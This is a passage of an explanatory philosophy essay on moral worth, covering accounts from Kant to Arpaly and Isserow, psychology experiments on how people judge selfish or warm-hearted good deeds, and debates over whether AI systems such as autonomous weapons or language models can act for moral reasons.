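Howard concludes instead that a reason is a fact paired with a goal. Two people might go to a baseball game because the Chicago Cubs are playing, one hoping to see them win and the other to see them lose. It would be odd to say that they went for the same reason. The first donor's reason pairs the fact that her gift will help the needy with the goal of helping them. The egoist's reason pairs the same fact with the goal of feeling pleasure, and it isn't a moral reason.

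Howard supports this with an argument about weighing reasons. Suppose the egoist can give $100 to one of two charities that do equal good. In invented numbers, her moral reason to support each has a weight of 5. She also has a prudential reason to support the first, with a weight of 1, because its work gives her the tingle. If reasons are just facts, the fact that the first charity helps the needy is both her moral and her prudential reason to support it. If we count this fact, the first charity wins 6 to 5. If we leave it out because it is partly prudential, the first charity loses 5 to 0. The correct moral result is 5 to 5, which we get by treating the fact as part of two separate reasons with different goals and weighing only the moral one.

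Howard's account also improves on Markovits's answer to the egoist, which is that creditable motives must not be merely instrumental. A person who gives to Oxfam only to reduce world hunger has a purely instrumental motive, but she surely deserves credit. On Howard's account, she gets credit because her goal is good.

But the account doesn't deal with Lucy. The relevant fact is that she promised, and she values keeping promises for its own sake. Her reason therefore seems to match the one that makes her act right, although she badly misjudges its weight. Howard could give her credit and say that her misjudgement reflects on her character or intelligence. Otherwise he needs an extra condition on how people respond to reasons, which is what he hoped to avoid.

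### Whether either motive can be enough

Isserow (2020), in *Moral Worth: Having it Both Ways*, argues that either of two motives alone can give a right act moral worth. The agent can do it because it is right, or because of the considerations that explain why it is right. Someone who, out of compassion, helps an old man carry his groceries deserves credit, whether or not she also acted out of respect for the moral law. Someone who acts on her moral convictions deserves credit too.

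Like Sliwa, Isserow denies credit to someone who decides what is right by tossing a coin, but she assumes only that the agent must at least be justified in believing that her act is right. Reliably true beliefs aren't enough if their success makes no sense from the agent's own point of view. Isserow adds that ruling out accidents completely will probably require more, such as that the agent's success be properly attributable to her.

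Arpaly argues that this kind of view is impossible. Her argument concerns Huck Finn cases, by which she means any case where someone does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, but believes it is wrong. These cases can be quite ordinary. Ted thinks that drinking is immoral, but he buys his friend Clarissa a drink because she is having a crisis and it will help her to talk. The argument runs as follows:

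1. If a motive gives right acts moral worth, it never produces a blameworthy act, leaving aside self-deception, mixed motives and the like.
2. A concern for rightness sometimes produces wrong acts, because people honestly believe that those acts are right.
3. So if a concern for rightness gives right acts moral worth, an honest belief that an act is right excuses the agent from blame.
4. If believing that an act is right excuses an agent from blame, believing that it is wrong deprives her of esteem.
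5. If believing that an act is wrong deprives an agent of esteem, people like Huck and Ted deserve none.
6. So if a concern for rightness gives right acts moral worth, Huck and Ted deserve no esteem.
7. If a concern for right-making features gives right acts moral worth, Huck and Ted do deserve esteem.
8. So these two concerns cannot both give right acts moral worth.

The first premise comes from Kant's remark that a good will shines like a jewel even when it achieves nothing. If someone honestly tried to act well and failed through no fault of her own, it seems wrong to blame her. The second premise requires that people can hold false moral beliefs honestly, rather than out of selfishness or hatred. Arpaly thinks Kant himself is an example. He believed masturbation was a grave wrong, most likely because everyone around him did and he never heard anyone question it.

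Arpaly supports the fourth premise by comparing moral ignorance with ignorance of ordinary facts. If Eve gives Sasha poison, honestly believing it is a vitamin, she isn't to blame. If she gives him a vitamin, believing it is poison, she deserves no esteem, even if she doesn't want to hurt him and only enjoys watching him swallow purple pills. If moral ignorance excuses people in the same way, it should also prevent them from earning esteem for acts they don't know are right.

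One might try to avoid the conclusion by giving a concern for rightness only partial credit. Arpaly replies by imagining a woman whose motives are 40 per cent benevolence, 20 per cent respect for autonomy, 20 per cent fairness, and 20 per cent concern for whatever she takes to be moral. If she comes to believe in racial purity, that last concern may lead her to act wrongly. If she is to blame, her mixture of motives can't give right acts full moral worth. If she isn't, her false belief must be what excuses her, and then Huck's false belief deprives him of esteem.

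The best reply is to reject the fourth premise. Eve thinks the vitamin is poison, so she can't be giving it to Sasha for the sake of his health, and her mistake leaves her without a good motive. Huck mistakenly thinks that protecting Jim is wrong, but he knows that he is protecting him and can do it for Jim's sake. A supporter of Isserow's view can therefore say that false beliefs deprive people of esteem only when they rule out a good motive.

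This reply doesn't settle the case of an honest Nazi, who commits crimes because he sincerely believes they are his duty. If a concern for rightness gives right acts moral worth, the first three steps imply that he is excused, which many people will find unacceptable. Requiring justified belief may not help, since someone who has never met a dissenter might be justified in believing something terrible. Sliwa's knowledge requirement works better because nobody can know that a wrong act is right, so a concern for rightness guided by knowledge never leads to a wrong act.

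Arpaly could object that the Nazi then has the same concern as people who earn esteem, and differs from them only in what he knows. In her view, nobody is a worse person just because of a cognitive shortcoming. But requiring knowledge for moral worth means only that good intentions are not enough to earn credit for a right act, which Ron's case already suggests. This is compatible with her view, since it does not imply that ignorant people are worse.

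### Verdicts on six cases

The table shows whether each person's right act has moral worth, with Singh's account as the combined view. Neither Kant nor Herman's 1981 paper discusses Ron or Dora, so those verdicts are inferences. Ron acts because he thinks duty requires it, but a Kantian could doubt that obeying his principle counts as respect for the moral law.

| Case | Kant | Herman | Right-reasons view | Rightness view | Combined view |
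| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopkeeper, honest for profit | No | No | No | No | No |
| Philanthropist, moved by sympathy | No | No | Disputed: yes if he acts for other people's needs, no if for his own enjoyment | No | Disputed: yes only if he sees their needs as moral reasons |
| Grieving philanthropist, moved by duty | Yes | Yes | Disputed: yes only if their needs still move him | Yes | Disputed: yes only if their needs are his reason for helping |
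| Ron, who spares Tamara because she is Jewish | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed: no for Sliwa, unclear for Johnson King | No |
| Huck, who protects Jim and thinks it wrong | No | No | Disputed: yes if Jim's personhood moves him, no if it is mere squeamishness | Disputed: no, unless he half-realises that he is doing right | Disputed: yes only if he tacitly sees Jim's personhood as a moral reason |
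| Dora, who keeps a promise she has forgotten | No | No | No | No | No |

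## How people judge good deeds with selfish or warm motives

Kant begins the *Groundwork* from beliefs he attributes to ordinary people, and later philosophers have argued largely from judgments about cases like the shopkeeper and Huck Finn. Psychologists can test some of these claims about what people think. In most of their experiments, participants read a short story about someone who does a good deed and then rate that person on a numerical scale. The researchers change one detail, such as what the person hopes to gain, and compare the ratings.

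### Charity for the sake of gain

*Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) reports four experiments. In the first, 162 adults read about a man who spends several hours a week volunteering at a woman's workplace because he wants to win her affection. One group read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and another that she worked at a coffee shop. In both versions he does the job well. Participants rated the shelter volunteer less moral than the coffee-shop volunteer, with averages of 4.75 and 5.62 on a nine-point scale, even though the shelter volunteer's work also helped homeless people.

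None of the main accounts of moral worth predicts this. Kant and Arpaly would both deny the shelter volunteer credit, but neither would rank him below a man who had the same motive and helped nobody in need. However, the difference disappeared in a third group, who read both stories. They gave the two men almost the same moral rating (5.11 and 5.33), although they thought volunteering at the shelter did much more good (6.46 against 4.90). This fits every position in the dispute, since useful results don't earn credit for a selfish motive on any of them. The third group's ratings are also better evidence about philosophers' cases, because philosophers usually compare cases side by side.

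Another of the experiments, with 145 participants, is closer to Kant's shopkeeper. Frank Mulberry, who owns a chain of department stores, wants to attract customers. He either gives millions of dollars to charity for the publicity or spends the same amount on advertising. Participants rated him lower for the donation, 5.70 against 6.34, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The order reversed when participants read about the alternative. Mulberry's rating was 6.53 for donating when they read that he could have bought advertising instead, and 5.49 for advertising when they read that he could have given the money to charity.

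Newman and Cain conclude that people judge a self-interested donor against someone who gives selflessly, but don't think to compare an advertiser with a donor.

Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated this experiment with 501 Americans, chosen to match the national population in age, sex and ethnicity. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. The difference was larger than in the original experiment, at 5.28 for the donor and 6.76 for the advertiser, and the reminders again reversed it.

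Participants also rated how deceptive Mulberry was, giving the donor 5.06 and the advertiser 3.36. An advertiser's motive is obvious, whereas a donor who wants publicity may be encouraging people to think he cares about sick children. If participants judged him more harshly for that, they were blaming him for a further wrong, which the theories of moral worth can easily allow for.

Deception explains the case of Daniel P. less convincingly, because his company openly takes a share of the money it raises. Newman and Cain asked 93 people to imagine choosing between Daniel and a cheaper fund-raiser who would bring in less. On average, participants would give up about $173,000 to avoid hiring him when raising money for a charity, but about $59,000 when raising it for a corporation. They also rated him as less moral in the charity version. Alcala and colleagues confirmed both findings. Even if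 Daniel deserves no credit, a charity that refuses to hire him leaves its beneficiaries with less money.

The remaining experiment suggests that people may withhold credit from self-interested charity without thinking it worse than no charity. Newman and Cain gave 206 people information about the clothing company Gap. People who read nothing about its charity campaign rated the company's morality at 5.86. The rating was 7.12 among those who read that Gap gave half the profits from certain products to fight disease, but 5.93 among those who also read that it kept the other half. Mentioning the profit removed almost all the credit for the donation but did not make the company seem less moral than if the campaign had not been mentioned. People did like and trust the company somewhat less.

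Lin-Healy and Small, cited by Barasch and her colleagues, found that people give less credit to someone who profits from a good deed even when she couldn't have foreseen the profit. A profit she couldn't foresee can't have been her reason for acting, so no account of moral worth supports giving her less credit.

### Donors who expect to feel good

*Selfish or Selfless?* (Barasch, Levine and colleagues, 2014) reports six online experiments on how people judge donors who are moved by emotion or get pleasure from giving. The last resembles Arpaly's comparison of the two Oxfam donors. About 280 people read about Jeff, who sees an article about hungry families in his community and gives money to a soup kitchen. The researchers varied whether he expected a particular benefit, and participants rated his moral character from 1 to 7.

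| Benefit | Rating if Jeff expects it | Rating if he doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tax break | 5.33 | 6.16 |
| His name in the local newspaper | 5.04 | 6.24 |
| Feeling happy | 6.04 | 5.66 |

Participants thought less of Jeff if he expected a tax break or publicity, but more of him if he expected to enjoy giving. They apparently see pleasure in helping as different from other personal gains.

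In the newspaper comparison, the Jeff who expects no publicity also gives anonymously, so participants may have been rewarding his anonymity rather than penalising the other Jeff for wanting recognition. The comparison between expecting to feel happy and not expecting to doesn't have this problem. Woo and Feldman noticed the problem when they planned to repeat this experiment and one other with 1,164 participants, and decided to vary only what Jeff expects. Espinosa (2024), in *Understanding how motives and emotions driving prosocial actions impact the moral assessment*, recommended their plan for acceptance before they had collected any data.

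Warm feeling before the gift had a similar effect. In the first experiment, 256 people saw a survey form that a donor to a children's charity had supposedly filled in. The more emotional the donor claimed to feel about children in Africa, the more highly participants rated his character. They gave a lower rating to a donor who said he felt nothing than to one whose form didn't mention feelings, which suggests that they expect donors to feel something.

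In another experiment, 351 people saw what they took to be a donor's physical reaction to a video about hungry children. Some were told that the instrument measured sympathy, and others that it measured distress, meaning the donor's own discomfort. Participants thought that highly distressed donors were more preoccupied with themselves than mildly distressed donors, but still rated their character higher (5.47 against 5.21). They assumed that a distressed donor also felt sympathy, and once the researchers controlled for this assumed sympathy, distress made no difference to the character ratings.

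People gave hardly any credit for feelings that didn't lead to action. In a third experiment, the person watching the video could either give a $2 bonus to the children or take it as an iTunes gift card. Strong distress improved the ratings of those who gave, but had no reliable effect on the ratings of those who took the card. This fits Arpaly's view that the depth of a concern depends mostly on what it takes to stop someone from acting on it.

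These results count against Kant's account of common opinion. He expects ordinary people to agree, once they consider the matter, that the philanthropist's kind acts have no true moral worth when he acts only because he enjoys spreading joy. But participants thought better of donors for their warm feelings, and they judged donors who expected to feel happy differently from donors who expected a tax break. If Kant treats sympathy like any other inclination, ordinary people do not seem to agree with him.

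The results are weaker evidence about Kant's main comparison, because none of the donors is described as giving from duty. The Jeff who doesn't expect to feel happy may be acting on principle, but he may also be giving out of habit. Kant wrote in his reply to Schiller that a joyful heart is a sign of a genuinely virtuous disposition, so he could say that participants preferred the happy Jeff because they took his happiness as evidence of a good will. *Emotions Signal Authenticity* (2013), a summary of three related studies, is slightly more relevant to the cold man. People were suspicious of donors who showed no emotion, even when the donors had logical reasons for giving. But someone can have a logical reason to give without believing they have a duty to.

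The right-reasons view better explains the overall pattern. Participants rated emotional donors more highly largely because they thought those donors cared about the people they were helping. In a conference abstract with the same title, Barasch, Small and colleagues add that people think well of a donor who feels good about giving, unless he explicitly claims that feeling good was his motive. Arpaly draws a similar distinction between two sorts of philanthropist. Participants seem to credit a donor for his concern and to treat his pleasure as evidence of it.

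### Impulsive and quick decisions

Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey (2003), in *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise*, asked people to judge good and bad acts done either deliberately or on an uncontrollable impulse. Participants blamed people less for impulsive bad acts than for deliberate ones, but praised impulsive good acts as much as deliberate ones. Two further experiments suggested that this was because participants judged people partly by their "metadesires", meaning whether they embrace or reject their own impulses. Participants assumed that someone overcome by an urge to help a stranger would be glad to have that urge, while someone who lashes out in anger would rather not have the impulse.

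If people praise an impulse only because they assume that the agent endorses it, the impulse alone doesn't earn the praise. The finding that impulsive good acts lose no praise would then favour spontaneous kindness over considered duty less than it first appears to. Herman could point out that this resembles her distinction between having an incentive and making it one's reason for acting. Arpaly denies that credit depends on endorsement, so the explanation in terms of metadesires fits her view less well than the finding itself does.

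Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013), in *How quick decisions illuminate moral character*, found that people think especially well of someone who does the right thing, and especially badly of someone who does the wrong thing, if the person decided quickly. Critcher and Inbar (2013), in *When Does a Defendant’s Impulsivity Exculpate vs. Incriminate?*, give the example of Kara, who finds a wallet full of cash in a car park. If she keeps it at once, she seems to have no scruples about stealing, whereas hesitation would suggest that she had some. By contrast, people tend to make allowances for impulsive bad acts, done in the grip of strong emotion.

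Participants took speed to show that the person was certain, and certainty to show that her motives were unmixed. This somewhat supports Arridge's case for spontaneity and Williams's objection to the husband who has one thought too many. But it doesn't count against the motive of duty, since Kara could return the wallet immediately because she thinks keeping it would be wrong. It's also obvious what is right in the wallet case, so someone who hesitates is probably tempted to keep it. A person deciding whether to report a friend's fraud may hesitate because she is trying to work out what is right.

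### People who do right while believing it wrong

The right-reasons view and the rightness view differ more sharply over Huck Finn, who protects Jim while believing he ought to turn him in, than over any donor. In *Huck vs. JoJo* (2014), Faraci and Shoemaker compare a case like Huck's with that of JoJo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf. JoJo's father, a brutal dictator, raises him to share his values, and as an adult JoJo does terrible things without seeing anything wrong with them. Both characters are ignorant of what morality requires because of how they were raised, but only Huck does the right thing.

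Shoemaker summarised several of their studies on the Oxford University Press blog (2015). Most people thought JoJo's moral ignorance made him slightly less blameworthy than a similar man with a normal upbringing. But they didn't think Huck's ignorance made him any less praiseworthy, and in some of the studies they thought he deserved *more* praise than someone who did the same thing after a better moral education.

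On Sliwa's account, the better-educated boy can earn moral worth for his act and Huck can't, so people whose judgements followed her theory would rate the boy above Huck. Arpaly can explain why people sometimes rated Huck higher, because helping Jim against his conscience takes more concern for Jim than helping him with its approval. Johnson King can accept some of the praise too, since she thinks Huck is praiseworthy for protecting a person, though not for acting rightly. Asking people how much praise Huck deserves for "what he did" doesn't show which of these two things they are praising.

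The difference between Huck and JoJo also bears on Arpaly's argument against views like Isserow's. Arpaly assumes that if false moral beliefs can excuse people from blame, they can also deprive people of esteem. Ordinary judgements don't follow this rule, since people partly excused JoJo for his ignorance but didn't esteem Huck any less for his. Isserow can cite this in support of her view, although Arpaly could reply that people are being inconsistent.

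Praise for Huck is also in some tension with the work on metadesires. He rejects the impulse that makes him protect Jim and blames himself for it, so people who judge others by their metadesires should praise him less. Perhaps they don't take his self-reproach at face value. In *Good Selves, True Selves*, Faraci and Shoemaker discuss a theory, based on work by George Newman, Joshua Knobe and others, that people tend to trace good acts to who a person is "deep down inside" and bad acts to something more external. Participants who think this way may suppose that the real Huck is on Jim's side. If they also suppose that he half-realises he is doing right, they read him as Johnson King does, and their praise is no evidence against the rightness view.

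Theisen and Andow (2026), in *The exculpatory potential of moral ignorance*, examined whether ignorance of moral norms excuses wrongdoing in the same way as ignorance of facts. Arpaly makes the same comparison in discussing poison and vitamins, but it concerns only blame for wrongdoing, as in JoJo's case. To test the rightness view directly, researchers would need to ensure that participants believe Huck has no idea he is doing right, then ask separately about his concern for Jim and the credit he deserves for acting rightly.

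### Whether participants are judging the act

Many of these experiments measure something broader than the credit someone deserves for a particular act. Barasch and her colleagues asked whether the donor was "sincere", "pure" and "nice", among other things, and Newman and Cain asked how ethical the man was. A participant who gives Jeff a low rating for wanting a tax break may think that this donation deserves little credit, or may suspect that Jeff is selfish in general. An experiment could help separate these judgments by describing someone with a long record of kindness who makes one donation for tax reasons, then asking about the donation and the donor separately.

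Participants may also be judging how a person is likely to behave in future. *Signaling emotion and reason in cooperation* (Levine, Barasch and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments using games in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. People expected players who relied on emotion to cooperate more than players who relied on reason, and they were generally right. It therefore makes sense to prefer warm people as partners, whatever credit their acts deserve. Kant could accept this, since he thought that acting from sympathy deserves praise but not esteem, and participants in these studies were not asked to distinguish the two.

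A single rating can also combine several judgements. In *Moral Bookkeeping*, Douven, Hindriks and Wenmackers suggest that people evaluate the parts of a moral problem separately and then add up the results. Someone who thinks that a donation did a lot of good but that the donor's motive was poor may give him a middling score, even if she thinks his motive deserves no credit.

Better questions would still show only what people believe, and those beliefs can be wrong. Most of the people Huck grew up among would have wrongly agreed that helping Jim was theft. A Kantian who accepts the argument from the good will can say that participants who admire Jeff's warm feelings are also wrong, but she then can't claim that ordinary moral understanding supports her view of sympathy. Arpaly can less easily give this reply, because she relies more on verdicts about particular people. She would have to worry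 if most people understood exactly what Huck believed and why he lied to the two men, and still denied him credit.

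## Whether an AI system can act for moral reasons

A right act can have moral worth only if someone did it for a reason. A gust of wind that blows a child clear of a falling branch does good, but it deserves no credit because it has no motive. Philosophers disagree about which motives deserve credit, but they all assume that the agent has motives.

A driverless car that brakes for a pedestrian is a less obvious case. The car brakes because its sensors detect her in the road, and her being in the road is also what makes braking right, so in a sense the car responds to the right-making feature. But a lift door reopens when it detects someone's arm, and nobody thinks the door is considerate. Reacting to the right facts does not seem to be enough to make those facts a machine's reasons.

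### The argument against autonomous weapons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, defend the widespread aversion to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Robert Sparrow had already argued that if such a weapon killed a noncombatant by mistake, nobody could fairly be blamed, including the commander and the programmers. Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that would apply even if the weapons made no mistakes.

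They offer two. One is that good moral judgement can't be reduced to rules, so a machine that follows rules can't reproduce it. This was more persuasive in 2015, when they had in mind narrow systems that could not hold a conversation or diagnose an illness. Nobody writes out the moral rules for a large language model, which learns to produce language from enormous amounts of text. Their other objection doesn't depend on how well the machine judges. In outline:

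1. When someone decides to kill in war, it matters morally that she does it for the right reasons, and not only that her target is legitimate.
2. To act for a reason, an agent needs some attitude towards it, such as a belief that it counts in favour of the act, or a desire that makes it stand out.
3. An AI system can't have attitudes of either kind.
4. So an autonomous weapon can't kill for the right reasons, even if it always selects the right targets.
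5. So there is a moral reason not to use autonomous weapons, though other considerations may outweigh it.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. One kills only people he may lawfully kill, but does it because he hates their race. The other is a sociopath who can't appreciate moral reasons at all. Most of us would be uneasy about either man, and more uneasy about a government that deliberately recruited thousands like him. They note that they could restate their conclusion in Markovits's terms, as the claim that autonomous weapons can't perform morally worthy acts.

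Our objections to the racist and sociopathic soldiers may not apply to the weapons. We object to the racist because of his motive, and to the sociopath because he lacks a concern that people should have. If a weapon has no attitudes, it is more like an avalanche, and nobody objects that an avalanche kills without the right intention. The relevant reasons would then belong to the people who deploy the weapon, and a commander who uses it to stop a massacre has a good reason.

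Purves and colleagues could answer that the commander doesn't decide about each person who dies. They accept that "autonomous landmines" are open to an objection that ordinary ones aren't, because only the autonomous ones would choose whom to kill. But on their own premises, it is unclear in what sense a mine chooses. Their argument works only if a machine that can't have motives is still enough like an agent for its choices to call for a good motive.

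They also mention a "merit gap". If an autonomous weapon performed admirably, there might be nobody to praise, just as there might be nobody to blame if it did something terrible. They think the missing praise would matter much less than the missing blame. This seems right, since people who escape death lose nothing if no one deserves credit for sparing them.

### Whether the argument also condemns driverless cars

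The second and third premises apply to any AI system. If a weapon can't have the right reasons for killing, a driverless car in an unavoidable crash can't have the right reasons for swerving towards either a cyclist or a wall.

Purves and colleagues hope that their objections don't extend to peaceful technology, though they don't think this is essential. They think the advantage of driverless cars is that the cars avoid practical mistakes, such as reacting too slowly. They cite reports that Google's cars had driven more than 700,000 miles without an accident, a distance over which a human driver would be expected to have about 2.5 accidents. They also limit their objection to life-and-death decisions, which autonomous weapons are designed to make but driverless cars seldom face.

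These differences matter, but the objection still applies to a car in the rare crash where it selects a victim, just as it does to a weapon. It carries less weight for cars only because they seldom face such choices and could prevent many deaths. Purves and colleagues allow that the objection to weapons could also be outweighed if the weapons were morally much better than human soldiers. If autonomous weapons spared civilians as effectively as good driverless cars spare pedestrians, it would be hard to accept the cars and reject the weapons on this ground alone.

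### The Kantian denial of freedom

Kantians have a more general reason to deny that AI systems act from duty. In *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Manna and Nath (2021) argue that moral agency requires a free will and the power to choose. On Kant's account, impulse determines what animals do, and a holy will can only do right. Human beings can resist their impulses but can also act against reason, which is why "ought" applies to them.

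Manna and Nath hold that AI systems follow only hypothetical imperatives, which prescribe actions as means to some further end. Programmers choose that end, usually the user's happiness or pleasure. Kant would call this heteronomy, meaning that something other than the agent's own reason determines the will. On this view, even a machine that could never break a moral rule would merely conform to duty, because it would still be following somebody else's instructions.

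Human choices also have causes, including upbringing and temperament, so we can't show that a machine lacks freedom just by pointing out that programming or training caused its behaviour. Kant didn't deny that human choices have such causes. As Manna and Nath explain, he thought that a second kind of causality exists alongside the causes that science studies, and that free will is an expression of it. He credited people with freedom because they are aware of being bound by the moral law, which he held applies to any finite being with reason and a will. Manna and Nath accept that he never explicitly ruled out non-human moral agents. A Kantian therefore needs to explain why no machine could have this awareness, and the fact that people built the machine isn't enough.

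### Sanwoolu's proposal: Kantian conduct without Kantian agents

Sanwoolu (2025) agrees that AI systems lack freedom in both of Kant's senses: they can't depart from what their design and data determine, and they can't give themselves a moral law. But Sanwoolu argues that Kantian ethics can still guide AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values. A child whose parents forbid lying may tell the truth out of obedience before she understands why lying is wrong. Similarly, an AI system could follow Kantian principles without being a moral agent. Sanwoolu calls this a shift from holding AI "morally accountable" to holding it "morally constrained".

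Like the acts of Kant's shopkeeper, the system's acts would conform with duty but have no moral worth. Sanwoolu describes a grocer who has charged fair prices for so long that he does it automatically, and says his conduct still counts as moral because he is capable of moral deliberation and autonomy. But these capacities can't be enough for moral worth, since Kant's shopkeeper has them too and gets no credit. Someone with these capacities can earn credit, but whether he does depends on why he acts.

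Sanwoolu proposes that an AI system form a maxim for what it is about to do and apply Kant's test of whether the maxim could be a universal law. Critics such as Jonathan Dancy object that the test doesn't determine which facts belong in the maxim. Suppose someone promised Toby $5,000 under duress. Under the maxim "I ought always to keep my promises", the person who made the promise must pay, but under a maxim about promises made under duress, they may refuse. People use practical judgement to see that the duress matters. Sanwoolu suggests that current language models have a functional equivalent of this judgement in self-attention, a mechanism that weighs each part of a text in relation to the others.

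Sanwoolu told Google's Gemini that a man called Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for Harry's maxim. Gemini answered that Harry was willing to waste energy, and that his maxim couldn't be universalised. When Sanwoolu asked for other possibilities, Gemini suggested that Harry might be unable to afford a better oven, and called the maxim in that case "trickier".

The exchange shows that a model can produce several plausible maxims for one act, but the test needs some way of choosing between them. The prompt didn't include Harry's reasons for using that oven, so Gemini had to make them up. A system applying the test to its own conduct might likewise produce a harmless maxim that had nothing to do with what led to its behaviour, and then pass whatever it did. Sanwoolu wants to constrain AI systems, not to give them credit. But a maxim includes the reason for an act, so even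 a constraint on maxims requires a way of knowing the system's actual maxim.

### Whether a machine could be a moral agent in principle

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, gives a different explanation of why existing systems aren't moral agents. On this account, moral agency depends on certain capacities, but conscious experience is not one of them, so a machine could qualify in principle, whatever it is made of. Semler also distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for their acts. Moral worth presumably requires the second kind, since nobody deserves praise for something they aren't responsible for.

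Semler thinks existing AI systems don't even have the more basic capacity to act intentionally, because they lack mental states. Some philosophers say that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a good way to interpret its behaviour, while others require internal states that represent the world. Semler thinks that language models and systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour, lack mental states on both accounts. In Semler's view, they also lack moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons.

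Semler reaches a conclusion similar to that of Purves and colleagues, but does not limit it to weapons. Semler argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to AI systems, even accurate ones, because this turns what should be a moral action into mere behaviour. An example would be a hospital that let a system decide who gets a donated liver. But the hospital's staff would still be acting when they adopted the system, and they might adopt it because it saves more patients. A more convincing objection is that each patient is owed a decision by somebody who can appreciate what is at stake for her.

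Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, also find no barrier in principle. They rely on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a full member of society needs two "moral powers": a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. Someone with a sense of justice, in his view, can act from principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them, which is close to Kant's distinction between acting from duty and acting in conformity with it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

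Howells-Whitaker and Lazar nevertheless deny that today's systems have the two powers, and they don't expect the powers to emerge by themselves as models improve. Developers would probably have to design and train for them. Since Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are discussing agents that can already plan and carry out long tasks, they evidently don't think this ability is enough.

They also require a moral person to have these powers over time, so they doubt that a language model running for a few minutes could be one. Moral worth may not require this, because it concerns a particular act. A stranger who pulls a child out of a river and dies the next morning deserves credit for the rescue. If an artificial system can act for reasons at all, it could perhaps act once for a good reason without being a person in Rawls's sense.

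### What each theory of moral worth would require

On the rightness view, a machine would need to have moral concepts and care about acting rightly. Language models use words like "wrong" and "unfair" fluently, but that alone isn't enough. A system told to "do what is right" might consult its moral judgements before every decision, but it would deserve credit only if it were trying to act rightly.

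The right-reasons view requires less moral thought. If Huck Finn deserves credit for protecting Jim while believing it is wrong to do so, a machine might deserve credit without any correct moral beliefs, or perhaps without moral concepts at all. It would still have to respond to the features that make its act right, such as a patient's pain.

Arpaly doesn't give credit for merely detecting the right features, so the driverless car doesn't qualify just by doing that. She requires moral concern, which she takes to be a kind of desire. Howard's idea that a reason pairs a fact with a goal helps to explain why detection isn't enough. The car responds to the fact that a pedestrian is in the road, but we can't tell from that whether it has the goal of protecting her.

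Suppose the car brakes just as hard for a shop mannequin that has rolled into the road. A human driver may do the same by mistake, but if she realises what it is, she no longer has the same reason to stop. A system would give better evidence of having a goal if it could tell people from mannequins, found new ways to protect people when the usual ones failed, and gave up other things to do so. Some would say such a system wants to protect people. Semler would still ask whether it has mental states, and a sceptic could say it only behaves as if it wanted something.

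The right-reasons view requires less of a machine's moral beliefs than the rightness view does, but no less of its motives. This is why Purves and colleagues can appeal to Markovits even though her theory doesn't require anyone to think about duty. If AI systems can't have beliefs or desires, their acts have no moral worth on any theory. If some can, a system that cares about people but not about rightness could get credit on the right-reasons view but not on the rightness view.

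### Moral performance and moral competence

In a *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between moral performance and moral competence in language models, without asking whether the models deserve credit. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, a model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs and is competent if it bases those outputs on morally relevant considerations.

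*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the distinction between competence and performance adapts one Noam Chomsky drew between a speaker's knowledge of a language and her use of it. We often explain people's good performance by their competence, but this is riskier with language models. One difficulty, which Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", is that it can be hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. A model whose training data includes decades of commentary on Huckleberry Finn could give an excellent answer about Huck with or without reasoning about his situation.

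They therefore recommend adversarial questions that a model is unlikely to have encountered before. They want researchers to repeat a scenario in different words and formats, since models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they were asked for a short reply or given multiple choices. They also want tests that vary morally relevant and irrelevant details separately. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, so a competent model's verdict should change when that detail is added, but not when the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday.

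Such tests can show which facts a model's verdicts depend on, which is evidence against mere imitation. They reveal less about its goals. In Arpaly's imaginary economy, where profit always favours right acts, the greedy shopkeeper's conduct would change whenever the morally relevant facts changed, so he could pass every such test and still deserve no credit. Haas and colleagues mainly want evidence that a model will keep behaving well when many people rely on it, and for that purpose his reliability would matter a good deal. They also acknowledge that moral norms differ between cultures and that clever questions will not remove this difficulty.

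In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) define "moral competence" differently, as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. This sounds more like Kant's conformity with duty than acting from duty. But they also criticise tests that point out the morally relevant features in advance, because noticing these features is part of the skill. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly criticise researchers for paying too much attention to models' verdicts and too little to their reasoning.

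### Recognising reasons and acting on them

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think that recent tests have underestimated the models. They re-examined MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers had written rubrics listing the points a good analysis should cover. When other researchers marked models' open-ended answers against these rubrics, the models typically scored between about 60 and 75 per cent. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write a rubric for each case, as the philosophers had, and used an automated judge to check how many of the philosophers' points appeared in the models' rubrics.

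On a sample of 100 cases, rubrics from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6, 88.0 and 89.0 per cent of the content of the human rubrics, respectively. In a separate comparison, rubrics from eleven models contained more than twice as many distinctive points as the philosophers' rubrics. Zhu and Lazar also attribute some of the earlier low scores to the human rubrics, 44 per cent of which were too specific by MoReBench's own standards. Rewriting these raised the models' scores by about 18 points on average.

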